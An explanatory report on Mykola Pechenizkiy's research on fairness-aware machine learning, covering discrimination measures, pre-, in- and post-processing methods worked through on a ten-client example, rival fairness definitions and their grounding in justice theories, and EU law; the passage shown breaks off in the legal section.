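# Mykola Pechenizkiy's research on fairness-aware machine learning

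## What is Pechenizkiy's fairness research about, and with whom does he do it?

Mykola Pechenizkiy is a Ukrainian-born computer scientist who holds the chair of data mining at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) in the Netherlands. Since 2009 he and a changing group of co-authors have studied fairness-aware machine learning, a field whose researchers measure and try to reduce unfair differences in a model's predictions or errors. He received his doctorate from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland in 2005 and came to TU/e in 2006, according to TU/e's *Short Biography*. He now also directs the university's Center for Safe AI and is an adjunct professor at Jyväskylä, according to TU/e's page *Mykola Pechenizkiy*.

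### The problem

The early papers concern classifiers, which are models that sort cases into classes, such as applicants who should get a loan and those who should not. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from past cases whose classes, called labels, are already recorded. The usual aim is to correctly label as many new cases as possible. If the people who made the past decisions treated women worse than men, the labels reflect that, and a classifier that matches them closely will also treat women worse.

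In their 2013 book chapter *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy use an invented bank as their example. The bank wants rich new customers. It trains a classifier on its present clients' sex, ethnicity, education and job type to predict who has a high income, and it sends a special offer to the people the classifier picks. In the client data, high incomes go mostly with being male and native, so native men would get most of the offers. This could happen even if nobody at the bank had discriminated, because the label is income and the records may well be accurate. The chapter therefore covers labels that come from prejudiced decisions as well as labels that correctly describe an unequal society, and it applies the same remedies to both. Some of the later argument about these remedies depends on the difference between the two kinds of label.

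Their motivation was partly legal. They cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984. From a sweeping reading of these statutes, they conclude that if the historical data contain discrimination, using an ordinary classifier without accounting for that discrimination would be illegal.

Deleting the sensitive attribute, the characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which people should not be disadvantaged, usually doesn't stop an algorithm from discriminating. Kamiran and colleagues point to the German Credit dataset, a public collection of records on loan applicants, in which credit rating correlates with age. Removing the age column doesn't remove the age discrimination, because other columns, such as whether the applicant owns a home, are good predictors of age. If older applicants got better ratings and owned homes more often, an algorithm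 trained without the age column would learn to favor home owners, and so would still favor older applicants.

Banks once did something similar by hand. In redlining, now abolished, they drew a red line on a map around areas where they would not invest, and so refused loans to people in particular racially determined neighborhoods. A loan officer with such a map did not need to ask about race. The word later came to cover any indirect discrimination, even when geography plays no part.

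Deleting the record of who belongs to which group also makes it impossible to check how the groups fare relative to each other. In a 2021 Eindhoven University of Technology interview, *Why ethics should be integral part of Artificial Intelligence*, Pechenizkiy calls it a paradox that learning unbiased models requires access to sensitive information.

### How the early papers measure discrimination

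The measure that Pechenizkiy and his first co-authors used is a subtraction. This report calls it the discrimination score:

discrimination score = (share of the favored group with a positive decision) − (share of the disadvantaged group with a positive decision)

The invented bank's table lists ten clients, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women have the positive label, "high income", so the score is 80% − 40%, or 40 percentage points. When the score is zero, all groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, a condition known as demographic parity. Kamiran and colleagues set this as the goal for the classifier, even though its training data have a 40-point gap.

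To score a classifier rather than a dataset, they hold back part of the data before training, run the trained model on it without the labels, and count the model's positive decisions in each group. Because this count ignores the true labels, a classifier could score zero and still pick the wrong people in both groups, so they always ask for accuracy as well.

The score also makes two simplifying assumptions, which the chapter states openly. It assumes that there is one sensitive attribute with two values, and that no other attribute justifies any part of the gap. The second assumption is strong. If the men and women in a real dataset differ in job training, for example, one might consider part of the gap acceptable, but the subtraction doesn't account for that.

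A model can also be wrong more often about one group than another. In *Facets of Fairness and Transparency in Student Learning Analytics*, Pechenizkiy (2019) called this "non-uniform accuracy" and the first problem "favoritism". His example of non-uniform accuracy was Gender Shades, an audit of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems' error rates were 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points higher on women's faces than on men's, and reached 20.8% to 34.7% on the faces of darker-skinned women. By 2019, he counted more than 20 measures of fairness in the literature.

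A developer can try to lower the score at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighing the records, so that an ordinary algorithm has no gap to learn. In-processing changes the learning algorithm, for instance how it grows a decision tree. Post-processing changes the trained model or its outputs.

### Co-authors

Toon Calders and his doctoral student Faisal Kamiran started this line of work at Eindhoven in 2008, according to *Fairness-aware AI*, a project page from Eindhoven University of Technology. Pechenizkiy co-authored a 2009 workshop paper with them on classifiers with "independency constraints", which require that predictions not depend on the sensitive attribute, and a 2010 paper on decision trees. The 2013 chapter includes reweighing, which comes from a paper by all three, and "massaging", which changes some of the labels in the training data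 and comes from Kamiran and Calders alone. In the interview Pechenizkiy described Kamiran's thesis, which Calders supervised, as the first anywhere on fairness-aware machine learning.

*Introduction to the special section on bias and fairness in AI* (Calders, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2021), a short piece that Pechenizkiy co-wrote, dates the start of the field to 2008–2010. It lists the Eindhoven papers alongside a 2008 study by Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, who looked for discrimination in databases of past decisions rather than trying to train models to avoid it.

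With Pratik Gajane, Pechenizkiy turned from how to satisfy fairness measures to what they stand for. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) matched the formal definitions of fairness then in use with theories of distributive justice, which concern who should get what share of a society's goods. Gajane later worked on fairness in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

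Pechenizkiy, Bamshad Mobasher and Robin Burke supervised Masoud Mansoury's doctoral thesis on biases in recommender systems, the software that suggests songs or products. Pechenizkiy's work with Akrati Saxena and George Fletcher deals with social networks, where the data are links between people rather than rows in a table.

Hilde Weerts has been his most frequent collaborator in the recent fairness work. In 2019 they and Werner van Ipenburg tested whether SHAP explanations, which split a model's prediction into the contributions of its inputs, help people who process alerts. Across two experiments with 159 participants, they found no significant difference in task performance, though large SHAP values influenced how participants reasoned. Weerts and Pechenizkiy then studied the moral and legal justification of fairness methods with ethicists and with lawyers such as Raphaële Xenidis. The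 philosopher Emily Sullivan leads a related project with him on counterfactual explanations, which show a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

The project page also lists the companies Rabobank, ING, DLL and Floryn as partners for work on banking and insurance, and the web shop Bol.com for work on recommender systems.

### Teaching, workshops and software

Weerts and Pechenizkiy teach a bachelor course on responsible data science for advanced students of computer science and data science. Eindhoven University of Technology lists its themes as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Students learn to define and quantify unfairness, to build models that take it into account, and to test explanations by experiment. In *Teaching Responsible Machine Learning to Engineers*, Weerts and Pechenizkiy (2022) reported that engineering students in an undergraduate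 course of this kind learned the technical material fairly easily when it built directly on the machine learning they knew. The students found it much harder to connect real-world effects on people with ethical considerations such as fairness. Weerts and Pechenizkiy called for realistic case studies in which students have to question the engineer's role.

The same gap between disciplines led to BIAS, a workshop on bias and fairness in AI at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. EasyChair's *BIAS 2020* (2020) lists the first workshop's five organizers: Calders, who had by then moved to Antwerp, Eirini Ntoutsi, Pechenizkiy, Bodo Rosenhahn and Ruggieri. They had planned it for Ghent but held it online on 18 September 2020, and accepted seven of the 21 full papers submitted. Calders and colleagues explain that most work in the field had dealt with the technology, and that the organizers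 wanted philosophers, lawyers and practitioners in the discussion.

The same five people are named on two journal projects. One is a 2021 special section of *SIGKDD Explorations*, with six articles that grew out of the workshop, on subjects ranging from criminal sentencing to how Twitter inferred its users' gender. The other is a special issue on the same theme in Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery, whose *Call for Papers* lists them as guest editors. The workshop has continued, apparently without Pechenizkiy as an organizer. Six organizers signed the call for the sixth edition, in Naples on 7 September 2026, by first name, and his is not among them (Defrance 2026, in *CfP*).

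In March 2022 his group helped organize a week-long workshop in Leiden. Lorentz Center's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) describes an approach nearly opposite to that of the 2013 chapter, which defined one measure for any table with a sensitive column. The workshop participants started from three settings (recruitment, welfare fraud detection, and banking and insurance) and asked whether people from different disciplines could agree on requirements for each.

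The group also contributes to Fairlearn, an open-source Python library. Developers can use it to compare a model's output across the groups of people it affects and to apply algorithms that reduce the differences. Weerts is one of its maintainers and the first author of the 2023 paper *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues). Most of the other maintainers on the paper listed Microsoft as their affiliation. Pechenizkiy is not an author.

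He was still active in the field in 2025 and 2026. He was a general chair of the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, held from 30 June to 2 July 2025. In *Fourth European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (EWAF’25)*, Weerts, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2025) describe its purpose as discussing algorithmic fairness within Europe's legal and social framework. In 2026 he was a senior area chair, overseeing the review of papers, for the large machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML and for FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability. Fairness is also part of his new center's program. Eindhoven University of Technology's job advertisement *Assistant Professors in Safe AI* lists it under "AI value alignment", alongside themes such as legal compliance and robustness to unexpected situations.

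### Talks and public views

The 2019 talk quoted above was an award lecture that Pechenizkiy gave in Montreal on 4 July, at a conference on educational data mining. The award was for an older study, with Gerben Dekker and Jan Vleeshouwers, on predicting which students would drop out. Their models were right about 80% of the time, and a student counselor who reviewed the mistakes found that a quarter of the "false negatives" were not mistakes. Pechenizkiy used the case to argue for looking beyond accuracy, at how the data came about and whether anyone could act on the predictions. "AI technology is not neutral", one slide read. He warned that blindly optimizing for key performance indicators (KPIs) can do harm even when the people who set them mean well. One of the open questions he closed with was whether fairness is "just another KPI as accuracy". That question is awkward for him because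 his early papers treated unfairness as a number to minimize.

He spoke on a similar topic the same year at ICICIS, a computing conference in Cairo. The conference's speaker page, *Mykola Pechenizkiy*, lists his talk as "The cross-roads of algorithmic fairness, accountability and transparency in predictive analytics".

Pechenizkiy gave the fullest statement of his general views in a TU/e interview in March 2021, two months after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which thousands of families, many from ethnic minorities, were wrongly accused of child welfare fraud. He said that ethics should be an integral part of AI and could no longer be an afterthought to an optimization problem. He also said that data are always biased in some way and that predictions necessarily reflect skewed data. He saw this as a normal condition of the work, and said that researchers "should stop blaming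 the data and make AI trustworthy by design", using models that people can explain and certify.

Pechenizkiy said the group's decision trees avoid discrimination "without losing in accuracy", but the 2013 chapter claims only that the loss is not too large.

He also thought that some predictions should not be attempted, even with help from ethicists. Using face or speech recognition to predict someone's sex or sexual orientation would be "plainly" unethical, and predicting IQ from facial features would be unscientific as well. He welcomed the ethical impact statements that conferences such as NeurIPS had begun to require, but he saw a risk of hype in AI ethics as well as in AI. In his view, much of computer science is "plain science" that probably has no ethical impact, and work that doesn't involve AI raises no questions of AI ethics.

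He partly blamed both sides for the poor communication between disciplines. Computer scientists tend to oversimplify real problems so that they can optimize them, he said, and social scientists often have no clear idea of what can be put into operation. He hoped for a common vocabulary but expected it to take commitment and extra money.

His most recent statement widens the subject from fairness to the testing of AI in general. In *Advancing the Science of Safe and Trustworthy AI Evaluation*, a keynote abstract, Pechenizkiy (2026) argues that success on benchmarks increasingly diverges from reliable behavior in the real world, and that systems optimized for benchmarks may still fail unexpectedly or behave unsafely after deployment. He names fairness-aware AI as one of the fields that offer lessons for evaluation. The problems he lists include Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure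 once people make it their target) and construct validity (whether a test captures what it is supposed to capture). He wants developers to supplement benchmarks with stress tests, adversarial tests and monitoring throughout a system's life.

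## How can a classifier be made less discriminatory, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The invented bank has ten clients, few enough to work through each of the early methods by hand. The table below comes from the 2013 chapter by Kamiran and colleagues, except for the client numbers. The last column gives each client's probability of a high income according to naive Bayes, an ordinary classifier that treats each column as a separate piece of evidence.

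| Client | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | High income | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | native | university | board | yes | 0.99 |
| 2 | man | native | high school | board | yes | 0.90 |
| 3 | man | native | university | education | yes | 0.92 |
| 4 | man | non-native | university | healthcare | yes | 0.76 |
| 5 | man | non-native | none | healthcare | no | 0.44 |
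| 6 | woman | non-native | high school | board | no | 0.09 |
| 7 | woman | native | university | education | no | 0.66 |
| 8 | woman | native | none | healthcare | yes | 0.66 |
| 9 | woman | non-native | high school | education | no | 0.02 |
| 10 | woman | native | university | board | yes | 0.92 |

### Changing the training data

Massaging, which Kamiran and Calders introduced in 2009, changes some of the labels. The developer first trains an ordinary classifier and uses it only to rank people by their probability of a positive label. Client 7 ranks highest among the women with a negative label, and client 4 ranks lowest among the men with a positive label. The developer swaps their labels, so three of the five men and three of the five women are now positive. The discrimination score falls from 40 points to 0, and the number of positive labels stays at six. The developer then trains the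 final classifier on the altered table.

The method picks borderline people because changing their labels should reduce accuracy the least. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a model of prejudice that provides another reason. In this model, a decision maker first judges candidates on merit, then adds a fixed amount to the men's scores and subtracts the same amount from the women's. This changes the outcome only for candidates near the cut-off, so their labels are the most likely to be wrong.

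Reweighing, from the 2009 paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, leaves the labels alone and makes some records count for more than others. If sex and income were independent, the share of clients who are both female and positive would be the share of women times the share of positives, 50% × 60% = 30%. The observed share is 20%. The weight is the expected share divided by the observed share:

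| Group | Clients | Expected share | Observed share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Women, negative | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Men, positive | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Men, negative | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 |

With these weights the two positive women count as three people and the three negative women as two. The men also come to three and two, so the weighted gap is zero. (In the introduction to the 2013 chapter, the authors assign the higher weights to unsuccessful women. That is a slip, as their own formula shows.)

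If a learning algorithm can't handle weights, the developer can draw a new training set at random, with each record's chance of selection proportional to its weight. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, also tried a version that duplicates or drops borderline records first. In their experiments, this version and massaging were especially good at reducing discrimination with minimal loss of accuracy.

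A developer can use pre-processing with any learning algorithm, but Kamiran and colleagues note that a balanced training set doesn't guarantee a balanced classifier.

### Changing how a decision tree grows

A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort cases into leaves, each with its own decision. At every step, the learning algorithm tries the available questions and keeps the one that best separates positive from negative cases. The 2013 chapter uses the Gini index to measure this separation. For a group in which a share *p* is positive, the index is 1 − (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which is 0 if everyone has the same label and 0.5 for an even mix.

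The ten clients start with a class impurity of 0.48. Splitting them by sex lowers it by 0.08, to an average of 0.40 (0.32 for the men and 0.48 for the women). Splitting by ethnicity lowers it by 0.16.

In *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) added a second calculation, which measures how well the same split separates the sexes. Splitting by sex separates them completely and lowers sex impurity by 0.50. Splitting by ethnicity lowers it by 0, because natives and non-natives are both half male. A good split should score high on the first calculation and low on the second, so ethnicity is much the better choice. A tree that split only by ethnicity would give positive decisions to the six natives, three men and three women. It would be right about eight of the ten clients, with no gap between the sexes in the rate of positive decisions. A tree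 that split only by sex would be right about seven, with a gap of 100 points.

The 2010 method uses information gain, which measures impurity by entropy instead of the Gini index but otherwise works the same way. Pechenizkiy and his colleagues tried subtracting the gain for the sensitive attribute from the gain for the class, dividing the class gain by it, and adding the two. According to *FairUDT* (Zahid, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which Kamiran co-wrote, subtraction and division did not reduce discrimination significantly. The sum did better when combined with leaf relabeling, and the 2010 method uses it. The sum favors splits that separate men from women, which is the opposite of the original idea but makes more sense given how leaf relabeling works.

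### Changing the decisions of a finished tree

Suppose an ordinary algorithm has grown a tree that gives a positive decision to every native client and to every non-native client with a university degree, but to no one else. The tree is right about nine of the ten clients. Four men and three women get positive decisions, a gap of 20 percentage points.

Leaf relabeling flips the decision at one or more leaves. For each leaf, the developer works out how many points of the gap a flip would remove and how many points of accuracy it would cost:

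| Leaf | Who is in it | Decision | Gap removed | Accuracy lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natives | 3 men, 3 women | positive | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Non-natives with a degree | 1 man | positive | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Non-natives without a degree | 1 man, 2 women | negative | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |

The method flips the leaf with the highest ratio and repeats this until the gap is small enough. Here one flip is enough. (The chapter lists 10 points of gap removed for each of the last two leaves, but its definition of the score gives 20. The leaves rank the same either way.) *Fairness-Aware Process Mining* (2019) uses a similar algorithm and equates finding the best possible set of leaves with the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Finding an exact solution can take very long, and taking the best ratio first is a quick approximation.

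The first row of the table suggests why the sum worked. Changing the label of a leaf with equal numbers of men and women changes both groups' rates equally, so the gap between them stays the same. To narrow the gap, relabeling needs leaves that are mostly male or mostly female, and the sum produces them.

Client 4, a non-native man with a degree, loses out under both massaging and leaf relabeling. He was the only non-native client with a high income. After massaging swaps his label, all natives in the table are positive and all non-natives negative, so the gap by ethnicity grows from 58 points to 100. The relabeled tree also accepts every native and rejects every non-native. Kamiran and colleagues warn that removing discrimination by sex may introduce discrimination by age, but they don't mention that the ethnicity gap grows in their own example.

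### The test on the Adult data

Because ten invented clients can't show how much accuracy a real application would lose, the 2013 chapter also uses the Adult dataset, a public collection of 48,842 records on 32,650 men and 16,192 women. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from attributes such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The share of high earners is 19.45 percentage points higher among the men.

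An ordinary decision tree was 86.01% accurate and had a discrimination score of 16.65 points, even though it did not use sex when making predictions. Trees with the modified splitting rule, trained on pre-processed data, were 84.44% accurate and had a score of 3.32 points. Their accuracy was 1.57 points lower than the ordinary tree's, and their discrimination score was 13.33 points lower. Leaf relabeling reduced the score to 0, with an accuracy that Kamiran and colleagues describe only as "reasonably high".

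The modified splitting rule did little on its own to reduce discrimination. The authors called this a "surprising failure" and asked for more research into the reasons. In their results section they credit pre-processing with making the rule effective, but in their conclusion they credit post-processing. Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, attribute the weakness to the rule itself, which measures how mixed the sexes are after a split rather than how unequal their outcomes are. Their own trees favor splits that directly reduce the discrimination score.

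The claim of "only little loss in accuracy" in the 2010 paper's abstract fits the Adult figures better than Pechenizkiy's remark, in the 2021 Eindhoven University of Technology interview, that the trees lose none. He also said that the method, which changes both the splits and the leaves, works better than cleaning the data first. This has some support, since relabeling reached a lower gap than the combination with pre-processed data, but without an exact figure it is hard to say how much accuracy relabeling lost.

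### Why demographic parity costs accuracy

Some loss is unavoidable when the groups' base rates differ, meaning that a larger share of one group truly belongs to the positive class. A perfect model of the Adult data would pick out exactly the high earners, who are 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women. Its discrimination score would be the full 19.45 points. (The two percentages come from Žliobaitė and colleagues, who print them as average incomes in thousands of dollars. That must be a mistake, as the difference between them matches the gap in high earners.)

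The perfect model would have to make errors to reach parity. It would make the fewest by changing predictions for the smaller group, here the women, until 30.4% of them are positive. That takes about 3,150 wrong predictions, or 6.4% of all records, so no model can satisfy demographic parity on these data and be more than about 93.6% accurate. In general, the maximum accuracy under demographic parity is 100% minus the product of the difference in base rates and the smaller group's share of the data. For the ten clients, it is 100% − 40% × 0.5 = 80%, which the relabeled tree achieves.

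Reaching parity can reduce accuracy less in a real model than in a perfect one, because a real model already makes errors. Suppose that 45 of the 100 people in a leaf have high incomes. The ordinary tree labels all 100 negative and makes 45 errors. Changing the label to positive produces 55 errors, so the tree makes only ten fewer correct predictions and 100 more positive decisions, which can help close the gap between groups.

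A fairer model's lower measured accuracy may partly reflect prejudice in the labels. In one of Kamiran and Calders's scenarios, an employment bureau's client companies have systematically favored white men for senior posts. The bureau's test data contain the same prejudice as its training data, so a fairer model will seem less accurate partly because it disagrees with prejudiced decisions. In another scenario, a bank can't observe whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss, so it uses ethnicity as a proxy. The more discriminatory model does predict risk better in this case, but Kamiran and Calders argue that using it would still be unacceptable. The Adult labels are incomes, so errors on them are mistakes about how much people earn, whatever the reasons for the pay gap.

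### When part of the gap has an explanation

All of these methods aim to remove the whole gap. But in the Adult data, women work an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. A model that fully equalized their predicted incomes would assign men lower incomes than women who work the same hours. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse discrimination and say that earlier methods, including two of their own, cause it.

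They propose splitting the gap into an explainable part and a bad part, and removing only the bad part. In their invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university. Medicine attracts 80% of the women but only 20% of the men, and the rest apply for computer science. Medicine accepts 20% of applicants of either sex and computer science accepts 40%, so the university as a whole admits 36% of the men and 24% of the women. The choice of program explains the entire 12-point gap. Something similar happened at Berkeley in 1973, when the graduate school admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants, although within departments there was a small bias in favor of women.

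In a second version, medicine accepts 25% of the men and 15% of the women, and computer science accepts 45% and 35%. The overall gap is now 22 points. The explainable part is the gap that would remain if each program accepted both sexes at the average of its male and female rates. Those averages are again 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, so the explainable part is still 12 points and the other 10 are bad discrimination.

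The explainable part depends on which average acceptance rates are used. Medicine actually accepted 17% of its applicants and computer science 43%, which would make the explainable part 15.6 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject these rates because medicine's is low partly due to bias against women, who are most of its applicants. A model that treated 17% as the correct rate for medicine would reproduce that discrimination through applicants' choice of program.

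Their remedy is to apply massaging or sampling separately within each program, and in their experiments this removed the bad part and left the explainable part. It works only if someone has already decided which attributes count as explanations, a decision they leave to the law or to experts in the field. They think working hours may suitably explain a difference in pay, but being a husband or a wife may not, because it is so close to sex. They also assume that past decision makers discriminated directly by sex and not through some other attribute.

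### How the early methods compare with recent work

In *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity*, Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues (2021) call the 2010 trees fundamental to the field but list several limits. The trees handle only one sensitive attribute with two values, and the developer cannot adjust the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They also aim for parity at a single cut-off, and the gap can be larger at another. Among the ten clients, the gap is 20 points if the bank sends its offer to everyone with a probability above 0.5, and 60 points if it raises the cut-off to 0.7.

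Pereira Barata and colleagues therefore judge a split by how it ranks people. They measure the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, which should be high, and the chance that a random member of one group ranks above a random member of the other, which should be close to 50%. For the ten clients, a man ranks above a woman 78% of the time, counting ties as half. The splitting rule subtracts the second number from the first, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each counts.

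Zahid and colleagues adapt leaf relabeling to clean data. They borrow uplift modeling, a marketing technique for finding the customers whose behavior an advertisement changes most. They compare the favored and disadvantaged groups instead of people who did and did not see an advertisement, and grow a tree to find the kinds of people for whom the two groups' outcomes differ most. They then relabel only the records they identify as discriminatory, not whole leaves. They report superior results on the German Credit data and on COMPAS, a set of US criminal justice records, but claim only robust performance on Adult.

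Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove a theorem that makes the choice between pre-, in- and post-processing look less important. *Fairness vs Performance* studies the best achievable trade-offs, those where a decision maker can't gain fairness without losing performance, or the reverse. For a wide range of fairness measures, these trade-offs depend on the population, on what the decisions are worth to those involved, and on the measure itself, but not on the stage at which the developer intervenes. The early methods are all heuristics, so any of them may fall short of the best trade-off.

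Wilms and Heitz also show that the best decision rules apply a separate cut-off to each group's probability of success. The ten clients fit this pattern. If the bank accepts men above 0.8 and women above 0.5, it picks exactly the six people who have positive labels after massaging. It is right about eight of the ten, the most that parity allows. A developer can't necessarily avoid such a rule by withholding the sensitive attribute. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, an in-processing method ended up with different cut-offs for the two groups without access to that attribute.

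## Which fairness measure is right, and is it justified to enforce it?

Most early methods aim for demographic parity. By 2017 computer scientists had proposed several rival definitions of fairness, and a model that satisfies one can violate another. Gajane and Pechenizkiy paired these definitions with theories of distributive justice so that developers could use the known objections to each theory to judge where the matching definition is suitable.

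### Definitions and theories of justice

Gajane and Pechenizkiy connect demographic parity to collectivist egalitarianism, and name affirmative action in India and the United States as its largest application. Critics say such policies ignore merit and reduce efficiency. Gajane and Pechenizkiy reply that selection without affirmative action isn't meritocratic either, because several studies have confirmed discrimination. They also cite a study from India that found no loss of efficiency. They take two familiar weaknesses of demographic parity more seriously. A legitimate attribute may explain the gap between groups, and a model can reach parity while picking the wrong people in each group.

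Individual fairness requires similar predictions for similar people. The developer has to choose a distance measure to define who is similar. In the invented bank, clients 3 and 7 are both natives with a university degree and a job in education, but the man has the label "high income" and the woman doesn't. If the distance measure ignores sex, individual fairness requires the same decision for both. The objection is that this definition depends on the distance measure. If the measure relies heavily on a proxy for sex, such as job type, the bank can discriminate and still satisfy the definition.

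Equal opportunity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro introduced in 2016, requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the model must accept the same share of each group's truly positive members. Gajane and Pechenizkiy match this with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of equality of opportunity. They object that Rawls leaves race and gender out of the attributes that affect a person's prospects, although both affect access to education, business and politics in many countries.

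The match is also rather loose. Rawls compares people with the same talent and ambition, whatever family they were born into, while the formula compares people who already have a positive label. If bad schools kept someone from qualifying, a model can reject that person and still satisfy the formula.

Gajane and Pechenizkiy wanted researchers to formalize two further ideas. Under Ronald Dworkin's equality of resources, unequal shares are fair only if they result from people's own choices, so society should offset circumstances that people didn't choose, including their natural talents. Amartya Sen's equality of capability concerns what people are able to do and be. Two people with the same opportunities may differ in their ability to use them, and Sen would compensate the one who is less able. Gajane and Pechenizkiy consider Sen's idea broader, because it covers social disadvantages attached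 to gender as well as natural ones. Both ideas are hard to turn into mathematics because they require a lot of information about each person. Critics of Sen add that his theory doesn't identify which capabilities are valuable.

### Equalized odds and its conflict with demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues also introduced equalized odds, which requires both false positive rates and true positive rates to be equal across groups. A developer who chooses it accepts the true label as a good reason for treating people differently, whereas demographic parity ignores that label.

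The relabeled tree from the ten-client example satisfies demographic parity but not equalized odds. It accepts three of the four high-income men and both high-income women, so the true positive rate is 75% for men and 100% for women. It accepts no low-income men but one of the three low-income women, so the false positive rate is 0% for men and 33% for women.

A short calculation shows when this conflict is unavoidable. For any group,

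share accepted = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

discrimination score = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates)

The discrimination score can be zero only if the base rates are equal or if the model accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make the model useless. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) state the same condition in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but its discrimination score on the ten clients would be 40 points.

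### What caused the gap, and what a prediction does to people

When base rates differ, a developer has to choose a fairness measure. Weerts and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what caused the difference and on how a prediction affects the person who receives it. They first released the paper as "Does the End Justify the Means?" and gave it its current title in a 2024 revision.

They build on a framework by Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. People are born with a potential and develop some of it, someone records the result as data, and a model makes a prediction from the data. Inequality between groups can arise at every step. Weerts and colleagues add a final step, the benefit or harm that the prediction brings. The measure that a developer could justify differs from step to step:

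| Where the inequality arises | Example | Measure it might justify |
|---|---|---|
| In people's lives | Poor access to good schools lowers a talented student's grades | Demographic parity, if everyone benefits from a positive prediction |
| In the data | Managers give women lower appraisal scores than equally good men | Demographic parity, if the groups are in fact equally qualified |
| In the model | The recorded symptoms predict a disease well in women and poorly in men | Equalized odds, if the labels are accurate |
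| In the effect | A job interview is worth more to people who are unemployed | Neither one in general |

The data alone can't show which row applies. If fewer women than men have positive labels, the records would look the same whether the cause was unequal schooling or biased appraisals.

Their disease example shows why the cause of a difference between groups isn't enough to determine the right fairness measure. Two groups have the same innate potential to develop a deadly disease, but group A gets it more often because it has less access to nutritious food. A model selects people for a preventive treatment that has severe side effects and benefits only those who would otherwise fall ill. Demographic parity would mean diagnosing fewer people in group A and denying them the treatment, even though the unjust cause might seem to call for parity. With invented numbers, suppose the disease will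 strike 20 of every 100 people in group A and 10 of every 100 in group B. If doctors treat 15 in each group, at least five future patients in group A go untreated, and at least five people in group B who would have stayed healthy suffer side effects without benefiting.

The case for parity is stronger in hiring. Weerts and colleagues assume that all applicants in their hiring example are qualified enough to benefit from an interview, so parity in interviews gives each group an equal share of a benefit.

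### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

Even when a fairness measure is justified, enforcing it may not produce the fair outcome that motivated it. A developer who turns the measure into a constraint assumes that it will remain a good measure, contrary to Goodhart's law. Weerts and colleagues test that assumption on the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which takes a finished model's scores and chooses a separate cut-off for each group.

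A cut-off implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10% accepts up to nine needless treatments for each useful one. Separate cut-offs for different groups treat the same mistake as more or less serious depending on who suffers it. That can be right. If managers have lowered all women's appraisal scores by about the same amount, a suitably lower cut-off for women cancels the bias. It works less well if a disease often causes no symptoms in one group, so doctors miss it. A lower cut-off would raise the number of diagnoses, but the doctors still wouldn't know which people to treat.

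Changing the cut-off also can't make a model better at telling qualified from unqualified people. If the model predicts worse for one group at every cut-off, the method achieves equalized odds by making predictions worse for the other group. It does this by making random decisions for people in that group whose scores fall between two cut-offs.

Suppose each group has 100 qualified people, and a model accepts 90 in the first group and 70 in the second. Refusing 20 more qualified people in the first group makes both acceptance rates 70% but helps nobody. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. The objection is weaker when places are limited, because an interview that one applicant loses can go to someone in the disadvantaged group. There is no such gain in the disease example.

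Leaf relabeling did the same thing to the ten clients: client 4 lost the bank's offer, and no woman gained one.

The lottery can give two identical people different decisions, and it makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Hardt and colleagues limit it to a band of scores where the model's predictions are supposedly uncertain. But the scores may be a poor measure of real uncertainty, and the method doesn't limit the band's width, so in the extreme case everyone in a group would get a random decision.

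Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are highly stylized and cover only short-term effects. The examples show that enforcing a measure can harm people, including those it was meant to protect, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers also doubt that engineers have the moral authority to make such choices alone, and want developers to disclose their moral reasoning.

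### Why the law is not a decision tree

In 2013 Pechenizkiy and his co-authors concluded that using an ordinary classifier on discriminatory data would be illegal. He was much more cautious in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), written with Weerts, Xenidis, Fabien Tarissan and Henrik Palmer Olsen. The paper warns that a developer who asks what value a fairness measure must have to comply with the law will usually hear some version of "it depends".

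EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic, and is allowed only in a few listed cases. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It is lawful if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

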